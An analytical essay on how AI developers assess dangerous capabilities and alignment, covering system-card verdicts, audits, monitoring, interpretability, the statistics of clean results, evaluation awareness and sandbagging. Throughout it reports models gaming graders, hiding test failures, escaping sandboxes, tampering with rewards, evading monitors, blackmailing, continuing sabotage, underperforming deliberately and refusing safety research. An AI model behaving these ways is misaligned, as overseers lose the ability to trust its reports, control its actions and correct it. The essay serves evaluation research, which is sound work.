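Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website analysing AI companies' safety claims, argued in 2025 that the companies mostly failed to explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet the company judged it just short of the High threshold and did not say what result would have changed that judgement. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but the comparison proved little because it hadn't ruled out the danger for Opus 4 either.

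Ho and Berg reached a similar view that month, finding that developers disclosed so little about their private tests that readers had to take the results on trust. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold at five times that score, or 125%, but didn't say whether the scale went above 100%. Disclosing the scale's range would be unlikely to help an attacker. Google DeepMind's and Meta's reports were less thorough than Anthropic's, and Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

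Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was right to add protection for Opus 4. The tests made it plausible that amateurs could build a weapon with the model's help, though they didn't show it. The criticism is therefore much more damaging to a developer that declares its model safe than to one that admits it doesn't know and takes precautions.

Developers have since explained more of their reasoning. Anthropic now publishes a cut-off for several of its automated biology tests and lists the weaknesses on which a verdict is based. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it uses to assess High biological capability from those for Critical, so readers can see which results bear on which claim. OpenAI has also added harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments,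 which it can't have seen in training. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

Developers have also become more open about doubts over their tests. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening, because the test may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. This admission is useful, but running more tests doesn't supply a missing argument, and developers still rarely say in advance which combination of results would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

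### The verdicts of 2026

Recent verdicts rest on quite different kinds of reasoning.

| Model | Danger | Verdict | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical | Working attacks, including on previously unknown flaws |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Biological and chemical weapons | High | Above the cut-off on three of four tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known weapons (CB-1) | Treated as reached | More capable than earlier models treated the same way |
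| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not reached | Few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, errors that only experts catch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automated AI research | Not reached | No sustained doubling of progress, and not close to replacing researchers |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Automated AI research | Not reached | Less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test |

Anthropic's CB-1 verdict needs little proof. The company says it is difficult to be fully confident either way, but it applies the stronger safeguards regardless, so a wrong verdict would lead only to some unnecessary filtering.

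Anthropic does rule out CB-2, but with less confidence than before. The card for the earlier Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, calls the verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and acknowledges that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable. Anthropic placed both models below the threshold but still restricted access to some advanced biology, which limits the harm if the verdict is wrong.

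Whether a capability result rules out a danger also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, recorded in a system card of May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording is more precise, but it also looks harder to meet. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met the old threshold. Readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same verdict without the change.

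Anthropic argued that Sonnet 5 was below the research threshold by comparing it with Mythos 5, a stronger model that it had already placed below that threshold. This earlier placement makes the comparison different from the one Stein-Perlman criticised. The argument is sound if Mythos 5 really was below the threshold and the tests cover the abilities that matter, and it avoids repeating expensive trials for every release. But any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it.

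The research threshold depends less on test scores. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of its AI progress. Speeding up one activity doesn't imply a doubling overall. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would make it less than 1.7 times as fast. A developer can therefore report very high coding scores and truthfully say that its research has not doubled in speed.

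Measuring the acceleration directly avoids the question of whether the tasks represent the threat, because the acceleration is the threat. But it is hard to tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI, since progress also depends on computing power and staff. A doubling in the rate of progress must also last for some time before it counts as sustained, so a developer that waited to observe one would recognise the danger only after it had begun. This is a good reason for Anthropic's policy of also counting a doubling it expects.

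## How developers measure alignment

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability in its model may still argue that the model is unlikely to use it unprompted. Developers use alignment evaluations to support this argument. Good conduct is harder to demonstrate than a skill, because a model that does not tamper with a server may be well behaved, but it may also have missed the opportunity or responded to signs that it was being tested. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence and compare each new model with earlier ones.

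### From training logs to the model's internals

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026, took over a hundred hours of expert time. It began with the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of these attempts. Another Claude model summarised them and rated how concerning they were, and researchers reviewed the results.

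In about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose, for example by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic considers this the most concerning trend in the model's training, because the model may be putting the appearance of success ahead of actual success. Anthropic found no matching rise in bad conduct. But it also had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions, and according to the resulting review, no evaluation tested specifically for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

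Staff and some customers then use early versions for real work, while automated monitors read most of the internal traffic. The monitors found Opus 4.8 trying to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. In one session, a grading model kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 planned to produce so much clean output that the failure messages would drop out of the part of the transcript the grader could see.

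Real work gives the model no test to recognise, but it consists mostly of routine situations and requires people to use the model before they know how it behaves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected customers, repeats the company's admission that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's practice, raises a similar objection. In September 2026, OpenAI put a swarm of 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem four days after it began training the underlying model, and the commentator argues that nobody could have known whether such a new model was aligned.

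Automated audits cover the unusual and high-stakes situations that pilot use rarely produces. One model, the investigator, plays the user and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used about 1,300 mostly handwritten scenarios and had two different investigators pursue each one, producing about 2,600 sessions. An investigator can invent tools and their results, insert fake earlier messages from the tested model, and rewind the conversation to try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Some sessions use real tools on isolated computers or continue from records of real internal work. Another model, the judge, scores each session on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse and using tools recklessly.

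Claude models investigate and judge other Claude models in these audits, so they could overlook faults they share or cooperate to hide them. To check for this in the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them without using the judges' scores. They found few important violations that the judges had missed and no sign of deliberate tampering.

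Targeted scenarios each test one kind of behaviour. In one, the model must tag an issue-tracker entry that does not exist. A well-behaved model reports the problem, while an overeager one creates the entry and tags it without disclosing this. Because the testers know the right response in advance, these runs are easier to score than an open-ended audit. Opus 4.8 overstepped less often than any earlier Claude model, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged initiative.

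Interpretability research examines the activity inside a model rather than the text it produces. Researchers look for internal patterns associated with a particular subject, such as being graded, and can suppress a pattern to see whether the model behaves differently. In Opus 4.8, they found signs of unstated reasoning about graders in a small but not negligible share of training episodes. A review of the transcripts alone would have missed these cases. The evidence is indirect, though, because researchers must interpret a pattern before they can count it.

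### What "better aligned" means in numbers

Alignment has no unit of measurement. When a developer calls a model better aligned than its predecessor, it usually means that the model had lower average scores or rates of bad conduct on most of the developer's own measures. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 include these comparisons:

| Behaviour | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Dishonest reports on its own coding work | About a fifth of Mythos Preview's rate and a seventeenth of Sonnet 4.6's |
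| Overconfidence | About a tenth of Opus 4.7's rate |
| Passing on flawed results without comment | 0%, a first for a Claude model |
| Private reasoning that doesn't match the output | Less than half of Opus 4.7's rate |
| Obeying malicious instructions hidden in coding material, one attack, no added safeguards | 7.0%, compared with 2.3% for Opus 4.7 |

The result in the last row is worse than before, but Anthropic reports it under "agentic safety" instead of alignment. A model can therefore be better aligned by the developer's definition while being easier for an outsider to hijack. Ratios also don't show how common the behaviour was originally, since a fivefold drop could be from 5% to 1% or from 0.05% to 0.01%.

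An average score can hide rare but severe misbehaviour. Suppose a judge scores 2,600 sessions from each of two models, with 10 as the worst possible score. The first model gets a 2 in every session, so its average is 2. The second gets a 1 in 2,574 sessions and a 10 in the other 26, so its average is about 1.1. The second model has the better average even though it is the only one that did anything terrible.

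Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model yet on essentially every dimension it could measure, though it also thought the model's greater capability and freedom made it the riskiest. Outside testers found exceptions in early versions. Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses, found that an early version was substantially more aggressive than two earlier Claude models when told to maximise profit. Another partner gave an early version the record of a research project in which someone had begun small acts of sabotage, and the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. Anthropic's later training may have reduced both tendencies, so a verdict on a model can depend heavily on which version the testers received.

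Improving a model on one measure can also make it worse on another. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonesty. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which showed no clear cases of such misconduct in Andon Labs' simulation but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. If Anthropic restores the business skills in a later model, it will need to check whether the dishonesty returns.

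OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays within its authorised scope more reliably. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Half as many flags doesn't necessarily mean half as many violations, since a model that conceals its violations better also gets fewer flags. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra may not have concealed violations in the simulation, since OpenAI bases its concern about evasion largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the possibility still makes the lower flag count harder to interpret.

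The commentary *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether so large an improvement is plausible. OpenAI released Sol and Astra less than two months apart, so the commentator suspects that it trained them in similar ways. If so, OpenAI would have had to correct serious reward hacking quickly, using techniques it had not used on Sol. OpenAI lists changes, including to the composition of early training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether they were large enough. The argument is a reason to demand strong evidence for the improvement, but it is not evidence that Astra is misaligned. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its caveats, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

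### Overfitting to the evaluations

An alignment score loses its meaning if the developer trains the model to do well on that test. A model trained on the test's scenarios may behave well in them but badly in slightly different situations. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target.

Overfitting can occur even if no test scenario enters the training data. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally well-aligned versions of a model and audits each one. If the random error in an audit score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best-scoring version will on average appear about 0.19 points better than it is. The developer picks that version and reports an improvement that doesn't exist. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove this bias.

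Machine-learning researchers guard against this by dividing their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between alternatives, and keep the third (the test set) for a final measurement. Anthropic applies the same idea to alignment problems:

- The held-out test consists of monitoring during training, audits, and monitoring of models in use. Anthropic does not train on these or try out remedies against them.
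- When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it. This is the validation set, which they use to compare possible remedies.
- The training data for the remedy comes from a third source, unlike either of the others.

Anthropic followed this approach after pilot users saw early versions of Mythos Preview gain access they should not have had and take destructive shortcuts. It added training environments that penalised such behaviour, deliberately made them unlike its evaluations, and did not check them against the evaluations while building them. It also did not reward the model for finishing the task, because doing so might have taught it to misbehave more discreetly. Remedying another problem, blackmail by models acting as agents, took several months. Anthropic has left some behaviours alone, including models leaking information to expose wrongdoing,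 because it has not studied the causes well enough to be confident of a principled remedy.

Anthropic's audits are not fully separate from training, because the company acts on what they find, so the results indirectly shape later training. Anthropic used the same version of its audit for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which makes their scores comparable, but staff learn more about a test each time they use it. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping one set of scenarios away from the people who train the models, or by having an outside organisation write new scenarios for each release.

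OpenAI amended Astra's system card after release to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. One of these was a honeypot, which offers the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and the amendment also clarified how it related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. Readers need these details to tell whether a good score reflects general improvement or practice on similar cases. OpenAI later changed some of the evaluations and published Astra's results on the new versions, so anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check that both were tested on the same version.

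### Errors in training

Investigators and monitors rely heavily on chains of thought, so developers try not to reward models for what their reasoning looks like. If the reward code has access to the reasoning, a model may learn to write innocent-looking thoughts without changing its actions. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred only in tasks using a graphical computer interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

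Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same error, so the error alone probably doesn't explain the increase, though it may have contributed. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in its wording, at least in mathematics.

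Anthropic had other trouble with its training environments. In February 2026, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it had discovered accidental training on chains of thought in some runs. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software.

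During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. This figure is a share of environments, while the 8% is a share of episodes, so the two can't be added together or used to work out how much of the training was faulty. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings from the new checks as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer than necessary.

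To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model of its Opus class on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking, then tested it in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the summer's incidents at OpenAI and AISI. The model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

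The comparison with the same model before training is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much broader misconduct. It doesn't show how much harm a few flawed environments do among many sound ones, because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed ones. It also doesn't establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic hypothesizes that remaining flaws in its training contributed to its own incidents.

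### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

A coherently misaligned model pursues largely the same bad aims in most of what it does, although it may conceal them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only in certain situations and is genuinely well behaved in others. Anthropic treats these as the ends of a spectrum and suggests placing a model on it by measuring the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned processing inside the model.

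Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than incoherent misalignment. A model that is misaligned nearly everywhere is more likely to be misaligned when a rare chance to do serious damage arises. It can also take small steps in one task that help it in another. Training penalises obvious bad conduct, so a model that is still coherently misaligned afterwards has probably learned to be careful.

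Audits are better at finding misalignment that many situations trigger, because they are more likely to include one of those situations. Suppose an audit of 1,300 varied scenarios detects misalignment whenever a scenario triggers it. If 1% of situations trigger it, the audit will almost certainly detect it. If only one situation in 10,000 does, the chance is about 12%. For these narrower problems, Anthropic relies more on pilot use and monitoring, which cover far more interactions. Neither will reveal in advance a problem that appears only after the model gets a new tool or a new kind of work.

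The calculation assumes that misalignment becomes visible when triggered, but a model might hide it. Anthropic argues that its current models keep secrets too poorly to do this reliably. In one test, it gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had an investigator try to extract it over long conversations. None of the recent models protected the password reliably. However, concealing a goal acquired in training may be easier than protecting a password given in the prompt, so the test may underestimate how well models can hide misalignment.

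Researchers can test an audit by training or instructing a model to misbehave and seeing whether the auditors notice. Automated audits without human help identified 7 of 10 models that Anthropic had instructed to behave oddly. In another exercise, Anthropic trained four models to be subtly misaligned, and the audit rated all four as less aligned than the comparison models. A person working with an automated auditor also identified three models trained to undermine Anthropic, without wrongly flagging either of two harmless ones. But in the most recent exercise reported in April 2026, the audit missed a deliberately misaligned model, although other monitoring detected its harmful behaviour.

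These exercises show that audits can find several kinds of serious misalignment. They provide less evidence about whether audits would catch a model skilled at hiding its misalignment, because only one of Anthropic's major exercises involved extensive effort to make the fault hard to find. That exercise used Claude Haiku 3.5, which is far less capable than the models Anthropic now needs to audit.

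### What a result of zero allows

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. They confirmed no sabotage by any model. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but the researchers reviewed a subset by hand and found that all of them were false alarms.

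A model can show no violations in an evaluation even if its true violation rate is above zero. If it commits a violation in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1−p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the p for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

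| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still compatible | Violations this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 2,600 | 0.12% | about 1,150 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

A developer would need about three million runs without a violation to show that violations happen less than once in a million uses. That many runs is practical for monitoring everyday use but not for elaborate audits that researchers partly check by hand.

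The rule also assumes that the judge catches every violation. If it catches 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), which is 0.14% for 2,600 runs. Repeated scenarios also weaken the result. Anthropic's 2,600 sessions came from about 1,300 scenarios. If a model always responded the same way to a given scenario, the second session would add no information, and the limit would be 3/1,300, or 0.23%.

The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Testers choose scenarios that tempt the model, so its violation rate in ordinary use may be much lower. But if the model behaves better because it recognises the test, repeating similar tests won't reveal the true rate. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, and their scenarios might never produce that confidence.

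Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, particularly research intended to change how models behave. A model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it, so these runs provide less evidence than runs in which the model did the work honestly. If 400 of 1,000 runs were refusals, excluding them would raise the upper limit on the sabotage rate from 3/1,000 to 3/600.

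### How results differ between testers

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing versions of one company's model, because each company designs tests around its own models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to address this by running their own alignment tests on each other's public models and publishing the results. Neither company chose the tests that the other ran on its models, but the two are competitors, and the models they tested are now old.

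AISI's case study used the same scenarios for models from both companies, but the researchers could read the Claude models' full chains of thought and not GPT-5's. They saw no mention of testing from GPT-5 and warned that this could be because they had less of its reasoning to read.

Petri, an open-source audit tool that the nonprofit Meridian Labs maintains, allows a more even comparison. Meridian and AISI ran models from several developers through the same 346 scenarios. They used investigator models from two companies and judge models from three, so that no company's models were judged only by a model from the same company. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than the other publicly available models on nearly all six measures. However, Petri simulates all the users and tools, so its scenarios are less realistic than the best of Anthropic's own.

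AISI also tested Opus 4.8 for sabotage of safety research and found that it behaved much like Opus 4.7. Neither model began sabotage unprompted. When AISI inserted the beginning of an attempt into the transcript, Opus 4.7 never continued it, Opus 4.8 did 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 7% of the time. AISI thinks the difference between the two Opus models is probably noise. The large improvement Anthropic measured from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 doesn't appear in this test because Opus 4.7's almost perfect score left little room for it.

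Two testers can disagree about whether a new model behaves better than the old one. Suppose a developer simulates everyday coding work, as OpenAI did for Astra, and the new model gets half as many flags as the old one. An outside tester then runs a cyber exercise in which the new model completes an attack on a forbidden target in 30% of runs, compared with 6% for the old one.

Both results could be correct, because a model has little reason to attack anything during everyday coding but plenty during a cyber exercise. The tester in this example also counts only completed attacks, so the rate could rise because the new model is more skilled, even if it is no more willing to try. The share of runs in which each model attempted an attack would help separate skill from willingness. Someone worried about real break-ins should give more weight to the cyber exercise. On its own, the halved number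 of flags for Astra is stronger evidence about its conduct in coding work than about its alignment in general.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica reports that reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%. The choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between Astra and Grok, but a different set of 25 could easily change the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%.

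The models ranked differently on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also does testing work with Anthropic and OpenAI and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. The prompt-injection results matter more to a company whose agents read email from strangers, while the reward-hacking results matter more to one that leaves agents to write and test code unsupervised.

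## Models that recognise a test

An alignment score is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in real use. Recent models often notice that they are in a test, and some then behave differently. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

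### Recognising, saying, adapting and underperforming

People use "evaluation awareness" loosely to mean that a model can tell a test from real use, that it says it suspects a test, or that it behaves differently because of the suspicion. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is one such change in behaviour. Each of these can occur without the next, so evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

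An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could usually tell AISI's sabotage scenarios from records of real use when researchers asked it to. But it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 12.7% of cases while working through the scenarios without a chain of thought. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned that they might be in a test, but did the task anyway and later reasoned as though the situation were real. A model can also adapt to a test without underperforming. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated less on a task when the prompt described it as part of a benchmark.

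### How well models tell tests from real use

To measure recognition fairly, AISI needed tests and real use that involved the same work. The researchers took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise each task, and ran the summarised tasks through their test harness, a more realistic version of Petri. They asked models to compare a real transcript with a simulated one and pick out the test. They also loaded single transcripts into a model's context and asked it whether the preceding work had been a test.

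On these ordinary tasks, most models picked out the simulated transcript less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The best model, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much more accurate on the sabotage scenarios, and they often explained that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than everyday coding.

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from suspicion caused by the task. Better engineering can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers that alignment tests cover arise only in tasks that nobody yet gives to models. Souly and colleagues point out that a test would still be representative if the same task aroused the same suspicion in real use. But a developer can't check whether it would until somebody gives the model such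 a task outside a test.

Counting how often a model says it suspects a test is easier than interpreting the count, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. With reasoning switched on, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, yet it was slightly better at recognising the sabotage scenarios when asked. Someone who looked only at how often the models mentioned testing would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was easier to fool. In one set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was in an evaluation, but conceded that this precaution was far from enough.

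Anthropic also checks whether a model recognises a test without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could link the model's internal sense of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

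cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates what the awareness did to Mythos 5.2's conduct, either in direction or in size. The choice in question might be a decision to behave better, or only a decision to mention the test.

Suppose an audit of 2,600 sessions finds no violations. By the rule of three, the violation rate is then below about 0.12%. If awareness shaped the model's choices in 43% of the sessions, a cautious reader would count only the other 1,482, and the upper limit would rise to 0.20%. Those 1,482 may also include few of the situations that the testers most wanted to cover, because the most tempting scenarios are probably also the easiest to recognise.

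### What awareness does to behaviour

The most direct way to measure the effect is to change only the information the model has about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the prompt for a honeypot task on which models tend to cheat, describing the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%, so the same information had little effect on the older model.

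peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work and one environment, and peralice picked the added line because it had been the most telling in earlier experiments. On another task, which had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot, Fable 5.2 did cheat. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

Mythos 5.2 shares Fable 5.2's underlying model, so the result makes it more plausible that Mythos 5.2's sandbox escapes fell partly because it recognised the tests. But cheating on a task and escaping from a sandbox are different behaviours, and Anthropic would need to vary the wording of its escape scenarios to check this explanation.

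OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, met the same difficulty in 2025 when they trained older models such as o3 and o4-mini not to pursue unintended goals covertly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of this behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also showed that awareness of the test lowered the rate, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

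Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared whether models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real Codex use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

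Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap mainly to what the models thought the test was measuring. When a model correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for an attack has good reason to ignore it.

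This part of the study compares runs that differed in other ways, so a confusing scenario could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. The researchers also warn that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, the study is a good reason not to "correct" alignment scores by assuming that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better.

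### Sandbagging

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can clear a model for release, so sandbagging could do more damage there than in most other tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the coverage of sandbagging in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would matter in a test that calls for deception. It might also underperform for a misaligned reason, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

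Evaluators test for sandbagging by giving a model a motive for it. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the context indicated that a high score might block the model's deployment or trigger "unlearning", training that removes knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model answered every question correctly in both versions of a question-and-answer test and scored 99.6% on a related task. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with this motive, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

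GPT-5.5 showed no clear signs of suspicion in 48% of samples, and its scores are so high that it must have answered correctly in nearly all of these. This is some evidence against the explanation that it answered honestly because it had spotted the trap, though it could have been suspicious without writing it down. The contrast between 52% and 0% suggests that the model recognised the test from the threatened consequences. In an ordinary capability test, the model isn't told the consequences, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if it worked them out for itself.

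Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos Preview deliberately underperformed in one transcript. In a test of AI research skills, the model had several submissions that were all unfairly good, and it chose one with a lower score to look less suspicious. The model was hiding an unfair advantage rather than a dangerous skill, but the case shows that it could consider how a score would look to the people reading it.

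A developer can make sandbagging harder by training the model briefly on the kind of task in the test, because a model rewarded for each success is less able to hide the skill. Anthropic did not do this when it tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task, reasoning that training directly against a monitor would produce unrealistically strong results. It did test a version trained to comply with harmful requests. That version performed slightly worse, so refusals probably weren't lowering the score, though the model could have had other motives for underperforming.

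### Whether a deceptive model would look any different

A misaligned model that could recognise tests and had the goal of being released would behave well during testing. Audits would find little, and its developer would publish much the same system card as for an aligned model. Critics of system cards therefore question what good results in them can prove. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* applies this argument to OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, and says it is hard to be confident about a model that is so aware of tests and so good at evading monitors.

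The objection applies to more than audits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of the August risk report for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code. It took 24 minutes and began its review by acknowledging its conflict of interest. A deceptive model that knew what would reassure readers might well begin the same way as an honest one.

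Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the whole assessment 98% of the time. If a misaligned model passes with probability a, then by Bayes' rule the chance of misalignment after a pass is 0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95 × 0.98).

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
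|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 68% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 57% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 100% | 5.1% | 0% |

If misaligned models pass the test 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated probability that a model is misaligned only from 5% to 4.6%. If they pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to 1.1%. Under the earlier release limit of about 2%, two developers with identical system cards could therefore be right to make opposite decisions. If misaligned models always pass, a pass slightly raises the estimate, because only aligned models ever fail.

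The table treats all misaligned models alike, although some would be much better at deception than others. If the 5% chance of misalignment is made up of 4% for clumsy models, which pass 20% of the time, and 1% for skilled ones, which pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers the total to 1.9%. Skilled deceivers then account for more than half of the remaining chance, up from a fifth, because the test removes mainly the models that would have been easiest to catch later.

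Further tests don't necessarily help. If each test independently caught 80% of misaligned models, passing two would reduce the chance of misalignment to 0.2%. But if the 20% that pass the first test do so because they can recognise tests, they will pass the second too, and the chance will stay at about 1.1%, the same as after one test.

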